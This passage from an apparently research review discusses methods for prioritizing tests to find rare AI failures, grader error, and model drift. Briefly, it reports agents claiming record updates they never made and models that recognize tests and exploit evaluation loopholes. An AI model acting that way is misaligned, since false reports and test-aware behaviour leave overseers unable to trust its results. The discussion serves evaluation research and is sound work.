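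When the tester ran 20% of the tasks, one of these methods found more failures than random selection for all 13 agents on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual. All six methods based on difficulty did significantly better than random selection, as did ranking tasks by length, which needs no model. Running a fifth of the tasks limits the lift to at most 5. Selecting difficult tasks didn't bring the same benefit for estimating an agent's success rate, which fits the earlier results for driving and the humanoid.

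These benchmarks already have working environments and checkers, so the study doesn't show what happens when the tester has to build them. It also doesn't cover failures as rare as 1 in 1,000.

*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) reports a much smaller gain. It compares prioritized test cases with random ones in 220 combinations of model, environment and question type. The prioritized cases were harder in 34% of the combinations, easier in 28% and equally hard in the rest.

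Developers of agent safety tests screen candidate scenarios, but not necessarily for predicted failure. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a language model generated 100 scenarios for each of 16 kinds of risk, and language-model scoring and fixed rules reduced each set to 67. Keeping 67% of the candidates would limit the lift to about 1.5, even if the screening had selected perfectly for failure.

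The outcome of a long run may also be harder to predict from the task description than that of a short one, because more can happen along the way, as in DreamTest's driving task. If so, it could make sense to score a run after its first few steps and stop it if it looks safe, as CoachNet does for a walking robot. This would save most of a run's cost, but not the cost of building the environment.

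### No agreed distribution of prompts

The car's failure rate has a clear meaning because the track generator defines what a random track is. Free text has no such generator, so a chatbot's failure rate depends on the collection of prompts. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, the same chatbot failed on 0.8% of prompts from one collection and 25.2% from another. Importance weights can correct for a filter's choices within a collection, but they can't be used to determine which collection is right.

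Wu and Hilton avoid the problem by specifying exactly how to generate each input, but most of the resulting inputs are strings of unrelated tokens. Jones and colleagues recommend using past requests from real users or requests from a small trial release. This gives a meaningful distribution as long as future users behave like past ones. People trying to misuse a model will change their requests when the old ones stop working, and Jones and colleagues don't test their forecasts under such changes.

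The choice of prompt distribution matters less when the goal is to find failures, because a failure is worth knowing about wherever the prompt came from. The tester still has to decide whether anyone would plausibly write that prompt.

### When the grader is wrong

A simulator can detect a collision with a wall almost perfectly. It is harder to judge whether a response is harmful or whether an agent has completed its task, and even a small error rate matters a great deal when failures are rare. Suppose a model fails on 1 prompt in 1,000, and the grader catches every failure but also flags 1% of harmless responses. It will flag about 11 of every 1,000 responses, and only one of those will be a real failure. A predictor trained on these labels would mostly learn which prompts lead to false flags, and the filter would then select more of them.

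Automated testers of agents make mistakes of this kind. *SpecOps* (2026) compares three such systems and counts 34 errors for its own, 152 for scripts written by a language model and 171 for AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent. The scripts sometimes reported their own programming errors as faults in the agent. Some checks accepted one specific outcome and rejected other valid ones. A filter that looks for tasks that agents fail will also tend to pick tasks with broken checks like these.

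Few enough responses are flagged that people can review them. Lee and colleagues suggest doing this, or using a stricter threshold for counting a response as offensive. Some failures can also be detected without judgement. Bousetouane found agents that claimed to have updated a record without calling the tool that updates it, and a simple program can detect this by checking the log.

### Failures in a new version

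A predictor trained on an earlier model works for a new model only if the new model fails in related ways. For language models, the evidence is mixed. *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (2026) examines two programs that use a language model to write tests for reported software bugs. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with the newer GPT-5-mini reduced failures overall, but failures caused by misunderstanding the bug report became more common. In one of the programs, the older model had no failures of this kind, so a predictor trained on its failures there would have had no examples of them.

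A tester can also start with a log that contains no failures. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a business search tool whose developers had adjusted its prompts until GPT-4-32k passed every test. With the same prompts, GPT-4.1 failed 2% of the tests and GPT-4.5-preview failed 2.7%. After such a change, *CASPER* (2026) proposes ranking groups of tests by how much the change is likely to harm the results, then running the highest-ranked groups first.

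A model's behavior may change from one day to the next even if its name stays the same. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) tests whether models reject problems that have no valid solution. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of 30 such problems in three runs, but only 12 in a fresh run about a day later with the same prompts. It is unclear from the data whether the company had changed the model or whether its results normally vary that much. Either way, a predictor trained on the first three runs would initially have been misleading about the fourth.

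A language model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test will pass any test it recognizes, whether filtered or random. Running random tests in parallel can therefore expose a predictor's blind spots, but not this problem.
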